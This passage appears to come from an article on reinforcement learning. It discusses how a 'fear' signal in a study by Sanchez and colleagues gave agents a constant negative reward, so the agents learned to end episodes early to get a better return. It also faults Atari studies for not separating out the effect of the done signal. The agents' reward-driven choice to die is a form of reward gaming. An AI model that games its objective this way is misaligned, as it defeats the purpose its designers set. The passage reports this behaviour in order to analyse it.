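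The fear of single images backfired because it gave the agents a negative reward at every step, about −0.49 on average, even when they were safe. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to a cost of living. At that rate and a discount factor of 0.99, living forever would be worth −49 and dying at once 0, so the agents learned to end their episodes early. When agents are trained with the done signal, a fear signal needs to be close to zero in safe places so that dying doesn't bring a higher return than staying alive.

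Sanchez and colleagues gave their agents information about death, just as a done signal does for a supposedly reward-free agent. But they chose the examples of danger themselves, described them, and also trained the same algorithm without them. The table shows how much longer the fear signal kept the agents alive. Most of the Atari studies report no such comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the score is due to the done signal.
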